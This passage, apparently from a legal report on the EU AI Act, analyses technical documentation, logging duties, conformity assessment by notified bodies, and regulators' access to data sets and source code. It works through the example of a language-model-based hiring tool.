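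| 2. Design and development | Development steps, outside components, design choices, training data, human oversight, tests, cybersecurity | That the tool runs on another company's language model, and how the firm tested the combination |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Whether the tool is less accurate for applicants over 50 |
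| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Why the firm reported precision and left out recall |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the process under Article 9 | Which harms the firm foresaw, and which remaining risks it accepted |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime | Whether the firm altered the tool after testing it |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Which claims rest on a standard and which on the firm's own methods |
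| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy | That the firm has formally declared that the tool complies |
| 9. Performance after sale | How the provider evaluates the system in use, including the monitoring plan | What the firm undertook to measure |

Point 2 is the longest and probably the most useful. It covers the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the system to optimise. If the firm adjusted its tool until the scores matched recruiters' past decisions, an inspector who reads this will suspect that the tool repeats those recruiters' prejudices and will know to test for them.

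The same point covers where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. The documentation only describes the data, so the authority has to request the data sets separately. The testing material is more concrete and includes the metrics used, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". On the natural reading, the provider must include every test report, even those with unfavourable results. The inspector can also use the signatures to identify people to question.

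Point 2 requires the provider to describe "the relevance of the different parameters", which fits opaque models badly. A firm whose formula adds up eight criteria can say how much each one counts, but nobody can state the relevance of each of the billions of parameters in a large language model. A firm using such a model would probably describe the instructions it gives the model and the criteria it tells the model to apply. That would accurately describe what the firm asked for, but it would be weak evidence of how the model arrives at a score. None of the nine points requires the source code or the parameters themselves.

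### How much detail is enough

The annex is mostly a list of headings, which leaves providers a lot of discretion over the detail. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont et al., 2024) mentions two earlier analyses of the draft Act, one of which divided the documentation duties into 20 pieces of information and the other into 50. Their scopes differed somewhat, but a file written to the shorter list could look very thin to someone who expected the longer one.

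National authorities may add their own expectations. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, goes well beyond the annex in places. The annex requires the versions of relevant software, while the guideline calls for a list of every library and component, with the dates on which the provider added and updated each one. It also calls for a diagram that marks which components are AI and which are ordinary software. Under the heading for the provider's name, it includes an account of the developers' roles and qualifications, which the annex doesn't mention. A provider could leave out that account without breaching the Act, though AESIA might ask it to explain the omission.

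There is little direct evidence about real files because no provider has to produce one for a hiring tool before December 2027. Researchers have instead examined the voluntary formats that developers already use, such as model cards, which are short standardised summaries of a model. Golpayegani and colleagues describe two comparisons of these formats. In the first, researchers checked the six most widely used formats against the draft Act. AI Factsheets covered the most, followed by model cards and a classification framework from the OECD. Most formats dealt well with data but lacked technical information about AI systems. In the second, researchers examined 36 formats and found that they did not represent the whole system and the context in which people use it.

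Both comparisons examine templates and give no evidence of how fully or honestly developers fill them in, which matters more to an inspector. But they suggest that a firm with excellent model cards would still have to write much of the file from scratch, including the part about what happens when a recruiter uses the tool. Some of that may be impossible to know before the first sale. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that risks depend heavily on the context of use, which may not become clear until customers have the system.

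An assessor can also review a file without running the system. Buscemi and colleagues list five activities for technical documentation, four of which are controls. The fifth, which they label a test, is to check whether the provider has compiled evidence of performance and linked it to the requirements.

### Keeping the file and handing it over

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The provider must do the same with the declaration of conformity, its quality management system documents, and any decisions by a notified body. The firm in the hiring example must therefore keep its file until at least February 2038. Each member state must make rules for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt. In one of AESIA's worked examples, a start-up that sells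 software for deciding promotions deposits the access details for its backups with a notary for ten years.

The file will change over the ten years. Article 11 requires the provider to keep it current, but Article 18 does not expressly require the provider to keep superseded versions. Suppose an authority opens a case in 2031 about rejections in 2029, and the firm has rewritten the file twice in between. Under point 6, the inspector should find a description of the changes, but perhaps not the old test reports. AESIA recommends version control, which would solve this problem if providers adopt it.

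The authority gets the file by sending the provider a "reasoned request" under Article 21. In the text that Osborne Clarke marked up, the provider must supply "all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate the conformity" of the system, in an official EU language that the member state chooses and the authority can easily understand. Article 21 sets no deadline. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who must keep the file and supply it on the same terms.

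The duty covers more than Annex IV, but a firm could argue that an engineer's email doubting the tool's accuracy is not "necessary to demonstrate" that the tool conforms. An authority that wanted the email would do better to rely on its general powers under EU market surveillance law.

### The simplified form

Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, may supply the contents of Annex IV "in a simplified manner". The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 staff. Both categories also have financial limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, companies that choose this option must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept.

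Recital 6 of the European Union's amending regulation justifies the extension on the grounds that small mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than smaller firms but struggle with similar administrative burdens. Without the change, a company would also have faced the rules for large enterprises as soon as it outgrew the smaller category. The argument about cost is sound but limited. If a full file costs €100,000 to write, that is 1.25% of yearly sales for a firm that sells €8 million and 0.01% for one that sells €1 billion.

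An obvious objection to letting smaller companies write less documentation is that company size does not measure risk. The harm a hiring tool can do depends on how many people it scores and how often it is wrong. A firm with 30 employees might score two million applicants a year, while a company with 5,000 might sell a similar tool to only three customers. The Act classifies systems by their use, so basing documentation requirements on company size seems inconsistent with the rest of it.

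The objection is strong if the form omits the test reports or the accuracy for each group, but weak if it only saves the provider from writing long prose. The wording suggests the latter, since the company must still provide "the elements" of Annex IV. AESIA also tells small firms that their documentation must cover every aspect in its guide. An inspector can use Article 21 to request whatever the form leaves out, so the loss would mostly affect an authority that wants to compare fifty tools quickly, because it would have to write to many of the providers again.

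The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized providers simplify some elements of their quality management systems if they have no partner or linked companies. Previously only microenterprises could do so. Small mid-caps do not get that option, but under Article 17 their procedures, too, should now be proportionate to their size.

### What systems have to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant for spotting risks and substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

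The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the provider decides which events are relevant. Buscemi and colleagues list four checks for record-keeping, all of them controls, such as confirming that a logging system is in place. An assessor could complete all four without reading any log entries.

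The list also includes logs that reveal tampering, which Article 12 doesn't mention. Article 15 requires protection against "unauthorised third parties", but this would not obviously stop a provider from editing its own records.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret these logs.

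Who controls the logs depends mainly on where the software runs. If the firm offers its tool as an online service, it will hold most of them. If the employer installs the tool on its own servers, the firm may hold none. The company behind the language model may have its own record of each request, and the employer's personnel software may contain the recruiter's final decision. An inspector who wants the full history of one application may have to ask all three. Article 21 gives authorities access to the provider's logs. For the employer's logs, they can rely on its duty to cooperate under Article 26(12) and on their general powers.

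### A sample log entry

The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for practitioners, recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes by users. An invented log entry for the hiring tool might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of scoring | 14 March 2028, 09:42:17 |
| Vacancy | Employer 0312, warehouse manager |
| Application | A-58817 |
| Tool version | 1.3 |
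| Language model version | November 2027 release |
| Input | Digital fingerprint of the CV |
| Score | 61 out of 100 |
| Explanation shown | Has led a team; has never worked in logistics |
| Recruiter's action | Opened at 10:05:12, rejected at 10:05:31 |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the applicant's CV file, and it changes if anyone alters the CV. The entry has no field for the expected output, because nobody knows what score this applicant should have received. Article 12 does not plainly require most of the fields in this example, so a real log may record less.

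| Question | What an inspector can learn from the entry |
|---|---|
| Which version of the tool scored her? | Version 1.3 |
| Did the language model change between two applications? | Yes, by comparing entries, if the supplier reports each new version |
| Did a person look at the result before rejecting her? | A recruiter had it open for 19 seconds |
| Would the tool give her 61 again? | Only by rerunning it, which requires the CV and the same versions of the tool and the model |
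| Why did she get 61? | Very little, because the explanation is itself an output and may not match what determined the score |
| Could she have done the job? | Nothing |
| Does the tool put women at a disadvantage? | Nothing from one entry, and nothing from a million unless someone adds the applicants' sex |

A single log entry is good evidence of what happened, but not of whether it should have happened. An inspector can learn more about human oversight by looking at many entries together. If recruiters departed from a hiring tool's recommendation in only 40 of 10,000 cases, the inspector would have reason to ask whether they were really deciding anything. The figure would not settle the matter, because recruiters would also rarely overrule an excellent tool.

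The logs also leave out events outside the system. For example, a hiring system's logs don't record people who never applied, or a manager telling recruiters to ignore every score below 70.

### Why six months may be too short

The technical documentation must be kept for ten years, but the logs may lawfully be deleted after six months. This matters for harms that take time to detect, such as the gap in interview rates described earlier, where employers interviewed 20% of the men and 17% of the women. Suppose ten employers use the tool, and each receives 200 applications from men and 200 from women a year, spread evenly.

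A full year of records covers 2,000 applicants in each group. The formula used earlier for the fifty employers gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 2.4 times that, and an unbiased tool would produce a gap at least that large about 1.5% of the time. The last six months of records cover only 1,000 applicants in each group, which raises the standard error to 1.7 points and the probability of such a gap by chance to about 8%. Many statisticians would call the first result significant and the second inconclusive, though the tool and the employers behaved identically in both.

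An inspector could argue, probably rightly, that keeping logs for six months is not "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a hiring tool. But the firm would answer that data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and that a rejected applicant's CV is a good example of data it should delete. A sensible compromise would be to delete the CVs early and keep the scores, versions and decisions longer, without names.

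An authority that opens a case should secure the logs at once. The Omnibus expressly allows the AI Office to order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents. It contains no matching provision for national authorities, which would have to rely on their general powers or national law.

### Checking a file that the provider wrote

The provider writes the technical documentation, chooses the tests and usually controls the logs. Article 99(5) therefore penalises anyone who gives a notified body or a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies, and the Omnibus extended that rule to small mid-caps. This cut the maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million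 from €7.5 million to €1 million.

These fines are lower than those for the breaches a false file might conceal. A provider that breaches its main duties faces up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and smaller companies again face the lower of the two amounts. For the firm in the hiring example, with a turnover of €8 million, the maximum is €240,000 for the breach and €80,000 for the lie. If an honest file would certainly lead to the first fine and a discovered lie would lead to both, the average fine for lying is *q* × €320,000, where *q* is the chance of discovery. This is less than €240,000 whenever *q* is below 75%.

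The calculation is crude, because authorities rarely impose the maximum fine, and a firm caught lying would also lose customers and might have to withdraw its product. But it suggests that the chance of discovery matters more than the size of the fine, and an inspector can raise that chance without any special access.

The easiest way to check the file is to compare it with what the firm has told others. The accuracy figures in the file should match those in the instructions for use. Sales material is also relevant, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional statements. A firm that advertises that its tool "finds your best hire automatically" would struggle to convince the authority that the tool only assists recruiters.

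Regulators can also check the dates and version numbers on test reports. A report signed in April 2028 can't have supported a decision to start selling that February, and a report on version 1.1 is weak evidence about version 1.3 if the firm changed the language model in between.

Regulators can use logs to compare the tool's test results with its results in real use. Suppose 30% of the applicants in the firm's tests scored above 65, but only 12% of 10,000 real applicants did. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the test applicants probably did not resemble the real ones. This would cast doubt on the accuracy figure in the file, though it would not prove that the tool is inaccurate.

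The inspector can check for altered logs by asking employers for their own records of the same decisions. If an applicant who complained still has the CV she sent, the inspector can also compute its fingerprint and see whether it matches the one in the log. A firm that falsified everything consistently would pass these checks, and the authority would then have to test the tool itself. Most misleading files are probably not falsified this thoroughly, and contain favourable choices more often than invented numbers.

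### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. An inspector then has to start from the assumption that the system conforms, but can rebut it by showing that the provider didn't follow the standard or that the system fails to meet the Act's requirements anyway. Without a standard, the provider has to show that the system conforms.

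The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which the Commission announced in October 2026, is on quality management, so at that point none existed for logging or for transparency towards deployers. Buscemi and colleagues used an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for their check on operational logs, but an international standard creates no presumption unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised one.

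Technical documentation may never get its own standard. Golpayegani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Commission's draft request to the European standards bodies did not include a standard for documenting data, models or AI systems, and that the bodies had not planned one.

In the hiring example, following EN 18286 would help the firm show that it has proper procedures, so an inspector would have less reason to examine how it approves changes or assigns responsibility. But the presumption of conformity would not cover the firm's chosen accuracy threshold, which the inspector could still question.

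Harmonised standards also affect the length of the technical documentation. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider can list the harmonised standards it has applied, but if it has applied none, it must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements. While standards for logging and accuracy are missing, inspectors should receive longer files and have no agreed criteria for judging them. Once the standards are available, the files will probably be shorter and easier to compare, but an inspector who doubts a system will need stronger evidence to act.

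## Examination before a system is sold

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must check it against the requirements in Section 2. Article 43 determines whether the provider or an outsider does this. Under internal control, the procedure in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider does the check itself, and no outsider sees the system or its technical documentation. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation.

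Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider can't sell the AI system until the body has approved both.

### Which systems an outsider examines

The table follows Article 43 in the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt when harmonised standards are missing.

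| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8, which include education, employment and essential services | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Any other biometric system | A notified body |
| Biometric system under Annex VII that police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
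| Product under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |

The firm in the hiring example assesses its tool itself. It can't use a notified body instead, because Article 43 requires internal control for employment systems. It could pay a consultant to examine the tool, but the consultant's approval would have no legal effect under the Act.

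Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications cover Section 2, so they have less choice than the table shows. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI covers quality management, not Section 2. The lack of standards therefore increases outside examination of face recognition, but not of hiring tools.

For regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III. EU product laws build these procedures from a common set of modules. In one module the manufacturer checks its own production, in another a notified body examines a sample of the product, and in a third the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system.

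Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues mapped the modules onto each law in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). Annex VII closely resembles module H1, which combines approval of the quality system with an examination of the design. They found H1 only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Under the original Act, a notified body could therefore approve some products without examining how the company manages its AI.

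The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have required notified bodies that assess products such as medical devices to assess the company's quality management system, but it would also have deleted the sentence that gave them access to data, tests and models. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some bodies could then approve a company's procedures without testing the AI itself. The amended Article 43(3) requires the assessment and keeps the access, so a body that assesses a medical device can see as much of the AI as one that assesses face recognition.

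Some products still do not need outside examination. Where a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they may continue to do so, provided that standards or common specifications also cover all of Section 2. EU law also exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even in the highest risk class. AI in a product counts as high-risk under Annex I only if the product needs such an assessment, so the AI in these exempt devices does not qualify. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnoses, where an error could kill the patient. They think the legislators probably didn't intend this exclusion, but the 2026 amendment did not remove it.

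### What a notified body can see

The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. It must declare in writing that it has not filed the same application with another body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* then gives the body access in three steps.

| Point | What the body can obtain | Conditions |
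|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | The technical documentation, and "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used" | For the data sets: "where relevant, and limited to what is necessary to fulfil its tasks" |
| 4.4 | Further evidence and tests from the provider, then the results of its own tests | For further evidence and tests: to enable "a proper assessment of the conformity" of the system. For its own tests: if it is "not satisfied with the tests carried out by the provider" |
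| 4.5 | "The training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters" | The four conditions below |

A notified body can obtain the model only if:

- access is "necessary to assess the conformity" of the system with Section 2;
- "all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted";
- those means "have proven to be insufficient"; and
- the body makes "a reasoned request".

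Access to the model also remains subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that identifies banned supporters in a football crowd. The company reports very few false matches in its file. The notified body examines the test data and finds hardly any dark-skinned women among the 50,000 faces, so it asks the company to test a better sample. If those tests are inadequate, the body has to run adequate ones itself. If the error rate then varies from test to test and nobody can explain why, the body could ask for access to the model.

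The company might reply that another 10,000 photographs would settle the question. Another test is nearly always possible, so if "exhausted" is read strictly, the body would never get access to the model. The word "reasonable" presumably prevents this, since it makes little sense to require tests that are unlikely to answer the question. But the body would have to argue this with the company, which is its paying customer.

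Despite these conditions, the notified body has leverage because it can refuse the certificate. A provider that wants to start selling therefore has a good reason to hand over the model, even if it thinks the body has asked too early. The body must give detailed reasons for a refusal, and the provider can appeal. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

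It is also unclear which parameters are "relevant". The term, like similar wording in Annex IV, suits a simple formula better than a large neural network, where the body would probably need every parameter. An examiner who can't interpret the parameters could still use the full set to run the model independently and check that it is the one the company intends to sell.

A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, and the provider can renew it after another assessment. Meanwhile, the notified body must audit the quality management system periodically. It may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its AI, and may test certified systems again. The provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment.

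The certificate and its annexes must contain the information needed to evaluate the system's conformity. An inspector who later investigates the stadium software can therefore start from an outside assessor's findings, while one investigating the hiring tool has only what the firm wrote about itself. Article 74 governs whether an inspector can demand a model's parameters.

### Who the examiners are

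A company can't simply declare itself a notified body. A national notifying authority first has to verify that it is competent and independent. "Notification", as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page explains, is the official message telling the Commission and the other member states that the authority has done so. (The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's network regulator.)

The Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that specify which systems each body may assess. It contains:

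- eleven product codes, one for each law in Section A of Annex I;
- three biometric codes, for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition;
- eight technology codes, for example for systems that process text or images.

To assess the stadium software, a notified body would probably need the Annex XIV codes for remote biometric identification and for images and video. The annex has no code for hiring tools, because they never go to a notified body. A single generative AI code covers every system built on a general-purpose model, so a body with that code might be good at testing image generators but have little idea how to test a medical chatbot. The Commission can add or change codes as the technology develops.

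Bodies that already assess products under the laws in Section A may also assess the AI in those products if their existing notification covered certain AI Act requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus lets a body submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and the product law, where the product law provides for one.

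The law is unclear on whether a body that applies on time may keep working while it waits for a decision. Article 43 sets only the deadline for applying, but recital 18 of the amending regulation describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If that limit applies even to bodies awaiting a decision, their power would end about six months before the Annex I duties begin, when many manufacturers will want an assessment. A slow notifying authority could then leave those manufacturers without an examiner.

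It is unclear how many bodies have been designated under the Act so far. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish a list of them and keep it up to date. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate bodies for AI in medical devices. A body with the necessary expertise in one of those countries may have nowhere to apply for designation.

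Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment required for a system under its exclusive supervision. The Commission must entrust the assessment to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider directly. The Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs it inadequately.

This will probably affect few systems. Most Annex III systems need no outside assessment, and the Office's authority over systems that a group builds on its own general-purpose model does not cover regulated products. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as face recognition that a company builds on its own model. The Office would also have to supervise those systems after they are sold. It would already know them well, but if it found a fault, it might have to admit that an assessment made in its name had missed it. Market surveillance authorities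 that act as notified bodies for police systems have the same conflict of interest.

### The dispute over self-assessment

The best argument for self-assessment is the shortage of examiners. To use invented figures, if 3,000 hiring and staff-management tools needed certificates and 20 notified bodies could each assess 30 a year, the first round would take five years. Annex III certificates last at most four years, so renewals alone would require 750 assessments a year. The notified bodies could complete only 600, so the queue would never clear. The same problem would arise whenever demand for renewals exceeded capacity. A start-up could run out of money while waiting for its certificate, while a large competitor could rely on income from its other products.

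Examination capacity can grow, though. Companies have little reason to train people to examine hiring tools while no hiring tool needs an examination. A requirement adopted well before it takes effect would give them a reason, and examination fees would cover the cost of training. Providers would pay those fees and pass some of the cost on to employers through higher prices.

Jacobs and colleagues argue against internal control. They say that examining a black-box system once is inconclusive, because its behaviour may be hard to predict and may change if it continues to learn. An assessor therefore also has to examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and return later to check whether it follows its own procedures. Notified bodies do both under Annex VII, whereas under internal control the provider assesses its own quality management system once and nobody outside the company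 audits it afterwards.

All four researchers work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits companies that assess conformity. The body might gain work if the duty to use those companies were widened. The researchers write in their own names, and their argument seems right regardless of that interest. The argument also implies that one outside examination before sale would add less than people might hope. If the hiring tool passed in February 2028 and its scores drifted a year later, the first examination would not have revealed the problem, but repeated audits might.

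The economic model by Burnat and Davidson gives some support to outside scrutiny. In the model, a vendor can limit the evidence that its own system and its customers produce, but not the evidence from independent audits. Strong enough audits therefore make the vendor reduce harm even when customers find it very hard to switch products. However, these audits expose the vendor to penalties, whereas a notified body decides whether a system may go on sale. The model therefore supports independent audits during use more than a certificate beforehand.

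Notified bodies are also less independent than public inspectors. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the use of private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A body known for demanding access to models and refusing certificates may lose customers to a less strict one. Annex VII prevents a provider from applying to two bodies at once but lets it choose which to apply to first. Bodies must report refusals to their notifying authority, which should make repeated attempts harder to hide.

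Article 43's treatment of missing standards is hard to defend. When no harmonised standard exists, a company may not assess its own face recognition system but may assess its own hiring tool, even though the lack of a standard makes self-assessment less reliable in both cases. It is reasonable to introduce outside assessment for face recognition first, because examiners are scarce and face recognition can arguably do more harm, especially in police hands. But those are weak reasons to exempt hiring tools permanently.

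The Commission can change this without new legislation from Parliament and the Council, because Article 43(6) lets it extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other uses in Annex III. It must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A limited extension might be sensible, such as requiring outside tests of hiring tools without a full audit of each company. But the Commission would first need evidence of how well internal control works. Providers' own assessments can't supply that evidence, so it would have to come largely from inspections of systems already in use.

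## Access to data sets, the running system and source code

If a market surveillance authority doubts a firm's account of its hiring tool, it can look beyond the technical documentation and logs. Article 74 of the AI Act lets it obtain the data sets the provider used and, as a last resort, the source code. The EU's general law on product checks also lets it enter premises, buy samples and take them apart.

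Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this kind of arrangement qualified transparency, in which expert bodies see what the public can't and in return keep it confidential. Söderlund considers the Act's powers of access broad, which is true for documents and data but much less clear for the running system and a model's learned parameters.

### Full access to the data sets

Article 74(12), as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to give the authority "full access" to the documentation and to three kinds of data set used to develop a high-risk system. The definitions in the table come from Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

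| Data | Use in development | What an inspector might learn about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fitting the parameters that the system learns | Whether the firm used recruiters' past rejections of older applicants as examples to follow |
| Validation data | Evaluating the trained system and tuning the settings that it does not learn | How the firm chose the score above which the tool recommends an interview |
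| Testing data | Independently confirming the expected performance before sale | Whether the test applicants resemble real ones |

The Act limits "full" access to data that is relevant and that the authority needs for its tasks. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, a legal commentary on Article 74, point out that the Act doesn't explain when access is relevant or necessary. A firm could therefore offer 500 test applications when the authority wants all 5,000. The authority would have good reason to object, since a sample picked by the firm can't show what the firm left out.

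Where appropriate, and with security safeguards, the provider must give access remotely, for example through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program exchange data with another. Remote access suits CVs quite well because the files can stay on the firm's servers. But a firm that records which files the inspector opens can work out what she suspects.

Article 74(12) binds only providers and covers only data used in development. It doesn't cover the job applications that employers have run through the tool since it went on sale, or their records of whom they hired. The inspector needs the logs or her general powers to see those.

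The data sets may also no longer exist. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that critics of the draft Act called the power to access them "unworkable" for that reason, and warned that forcing companies to keep data sets could conflict with data protection law. The legislators kept the power despite these objections.

### The general powers of inspectors

Article 74(12) leaves intact the powers in Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the law on product checks. Each member state must give its authorities at least the powers listed in Article 14(4). The table lists the powers most useful for software, based on the consolidated text published by the European Union (2024).

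| Point | Power | Possible use on the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Demand documents, data and technical information in any format, including access to embedded software where necessary to assess compliance, and take copies | Copy the logs before the firm lawfully deletes them |
| (b) | Demand information about the supply chain, distribution and technically identical products | Find out which employers bought the tool |
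| (d) | Inspect sites without notice and check products physically | See how recruiters use the scores |
| (e) | Enter business premises to obtain evidence | Look for test results that are missing from the file |
| (f) | Open an investigation on its own initiative | Examine a tool that nobody has complained about |
| (j) | Acquire samples, under a cover identity if need be, then inspect and reverse-engineer them | Subscribe as an invented employer and submit invented CVs |

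These powers apply to deployers as well as providers, because Article 74(1) counts every operator under the AI Act as an economic operator under the older law.

Article 74(5) allows authorities to use the powers in points (d) and (j) remotely. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think this means that an authority need not be in the same country as the company, but they find no explanation in the Act. This reading works well for online software. An official in Lisbon can acquire a sample remotely by opening an account with a firm in Helsinki and testing its tool. A remote inspection without notice is harder to imagine, since somebody at the firm has to share a screen.

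Authorities must also use these powers proportionately and respect data protection law. Member states may let the authority act alone or require it to go through another public body or a court, so an inspection may need a judge's approval in some countries but not others. If the evidence is in another member state, the authority can ask its counterpart there for it. The counterpart normally has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

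Regulators must give a company at least 10 working days to state its views before they issue a "measure, decision or order", unless the matter is urgent. Read literally, this rule covers an order to hand over data, though it can hardly cover an unannounced inspection.

### Source code as a last resort

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request for it and meet both of these conditions:

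- it needs the code to assess whether the high-risk system conforms to Chapter III, Section 2; and
- tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The first condition rules out some investigations. If an authority accepts that a tool conforms but still thinks it is dangerous, the authority can't use Article 74(13) to find out why. It also can't use Article 74(13) to investigate an employer who ignores the instructions for use, because the employer's duties aren't in Section 2.

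The second condition is easier to meet than the one for notified bodies. Under Annex VII, a notified body has to exhaust the other reasonable means and also show that they were insufficient. An inspector has to do only one of these, so she can explain why another test would not help without first running every test the firm suggests. The difference is sensible because a notified body can refuse the certificate, while an inspector is often dealing with a system that already affects people.

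Trade policy is part of the background to these conditions. Many digital trade agreements commit governments not to require "the transfer of, or access to, source code", according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024). The EU has sought such commitments itself. In January 2021, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the legal scholar Kristina Irion presented a study on the risks of that position to members of the European Parliament and the Commission. According to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), the findings mattered for any future EU rules requiring access to an AI system's code or interfaces.

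A power to demand source code only in a particular case, and with reasons, is easier to defend in a trade dispute than a general duty to hand it over. It is uncertain how much this influenced the Act's wording. Companies also lobbied directly. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite reports that Microsoft and Google were among those worried about their intellectual property.

### The hiring example, from complaint to code

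In March 2029 a trade union complains that the hiring tool gives lower scores to people who have taken time out of work. The inspector asks for the documentation and the testing data under Article 74(12). Of the 5,000 test applications, only 40 show an employment gap of more than a year, and the firm never compared their scores with those of the other applications. She already has grounds to question whether the data are "sufficiently representative", as Article 10 requires.

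She then subscribes under the name of an invented employer and submits 200 pairs of CVs. The CVs in each pair are identical except that one shows a two-year gap. On average, the CV with the gap scores eight points lower. The firm replies that recent experience matters in most jobs and that the tool has correctly learned this.

If the regulator now asks for the source code, the firm can object that she doesn't need it because her test has already shown the penalty. If the test had been inconclusive, the firm would have told her to run a better one. Her best reply is to name something that tests can't reveal, such as whether the firm programmed the penalty itself. This is relevant to Section 2 because Article 9 requires a provider to identify known and foreseeable risks, and the firm must have known about a penalty that it wrote.

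If she gets the code, she may find a line that subtracts eight points for any gap longer than twelve months, which would explain the penalty. Or the code may do little more than send each CV to the language model with written instructions and pass on the model's score. In that case she learns that the penalty arises in the model, but not why.

Tech Policy Press' commentary *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* calls source code the starting point of an audit because it reveals the rules and weightings that the developer chose. It adds that auditors need logs and records of inputs and outputs. Source code is a doubtful starting point for auditing a tool built on a language model, since the developer may have chosen very few of the tool's rules.

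The written instructions are in plain English, but the firm probably stores them among its code files and could demand that the authority meet the conditions for access to source code in Article 74(13) before seeing them. The authority could answer that the instructions are a main design choice, which the technical documentation has to describe. I expect the authority would then get at least an accurate description of them, though perhaps not the exact wording.

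### Are parameters source code?

Take a much simpler hiring tool, which calculates a score as follows:

score = 40 + 3 × (years of experience) + 10 (if the applicant has led a team) − *w* × (years out of work)

The tool learned the parameter *w* from past hiring decisions and keeps its value in a separate file. With the same source code, an applicant who has five years of experience, has led a team and has spent three years out of work scores 65 if *w* is 0 and 50 if *w* is 5. An inspector who has the code but not the parameters knows that the tool can penalise time out of work, but not whether it does. An inspector who has only the code of a large language model can tell even less about what the model rewards.

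Annex VII lets notified bodies obtain "the training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, under strict conditions. Article 74 mentions only documentation, data sets and source code. There are three ways to read this difference, and no court or official guideline has settled which is correct.

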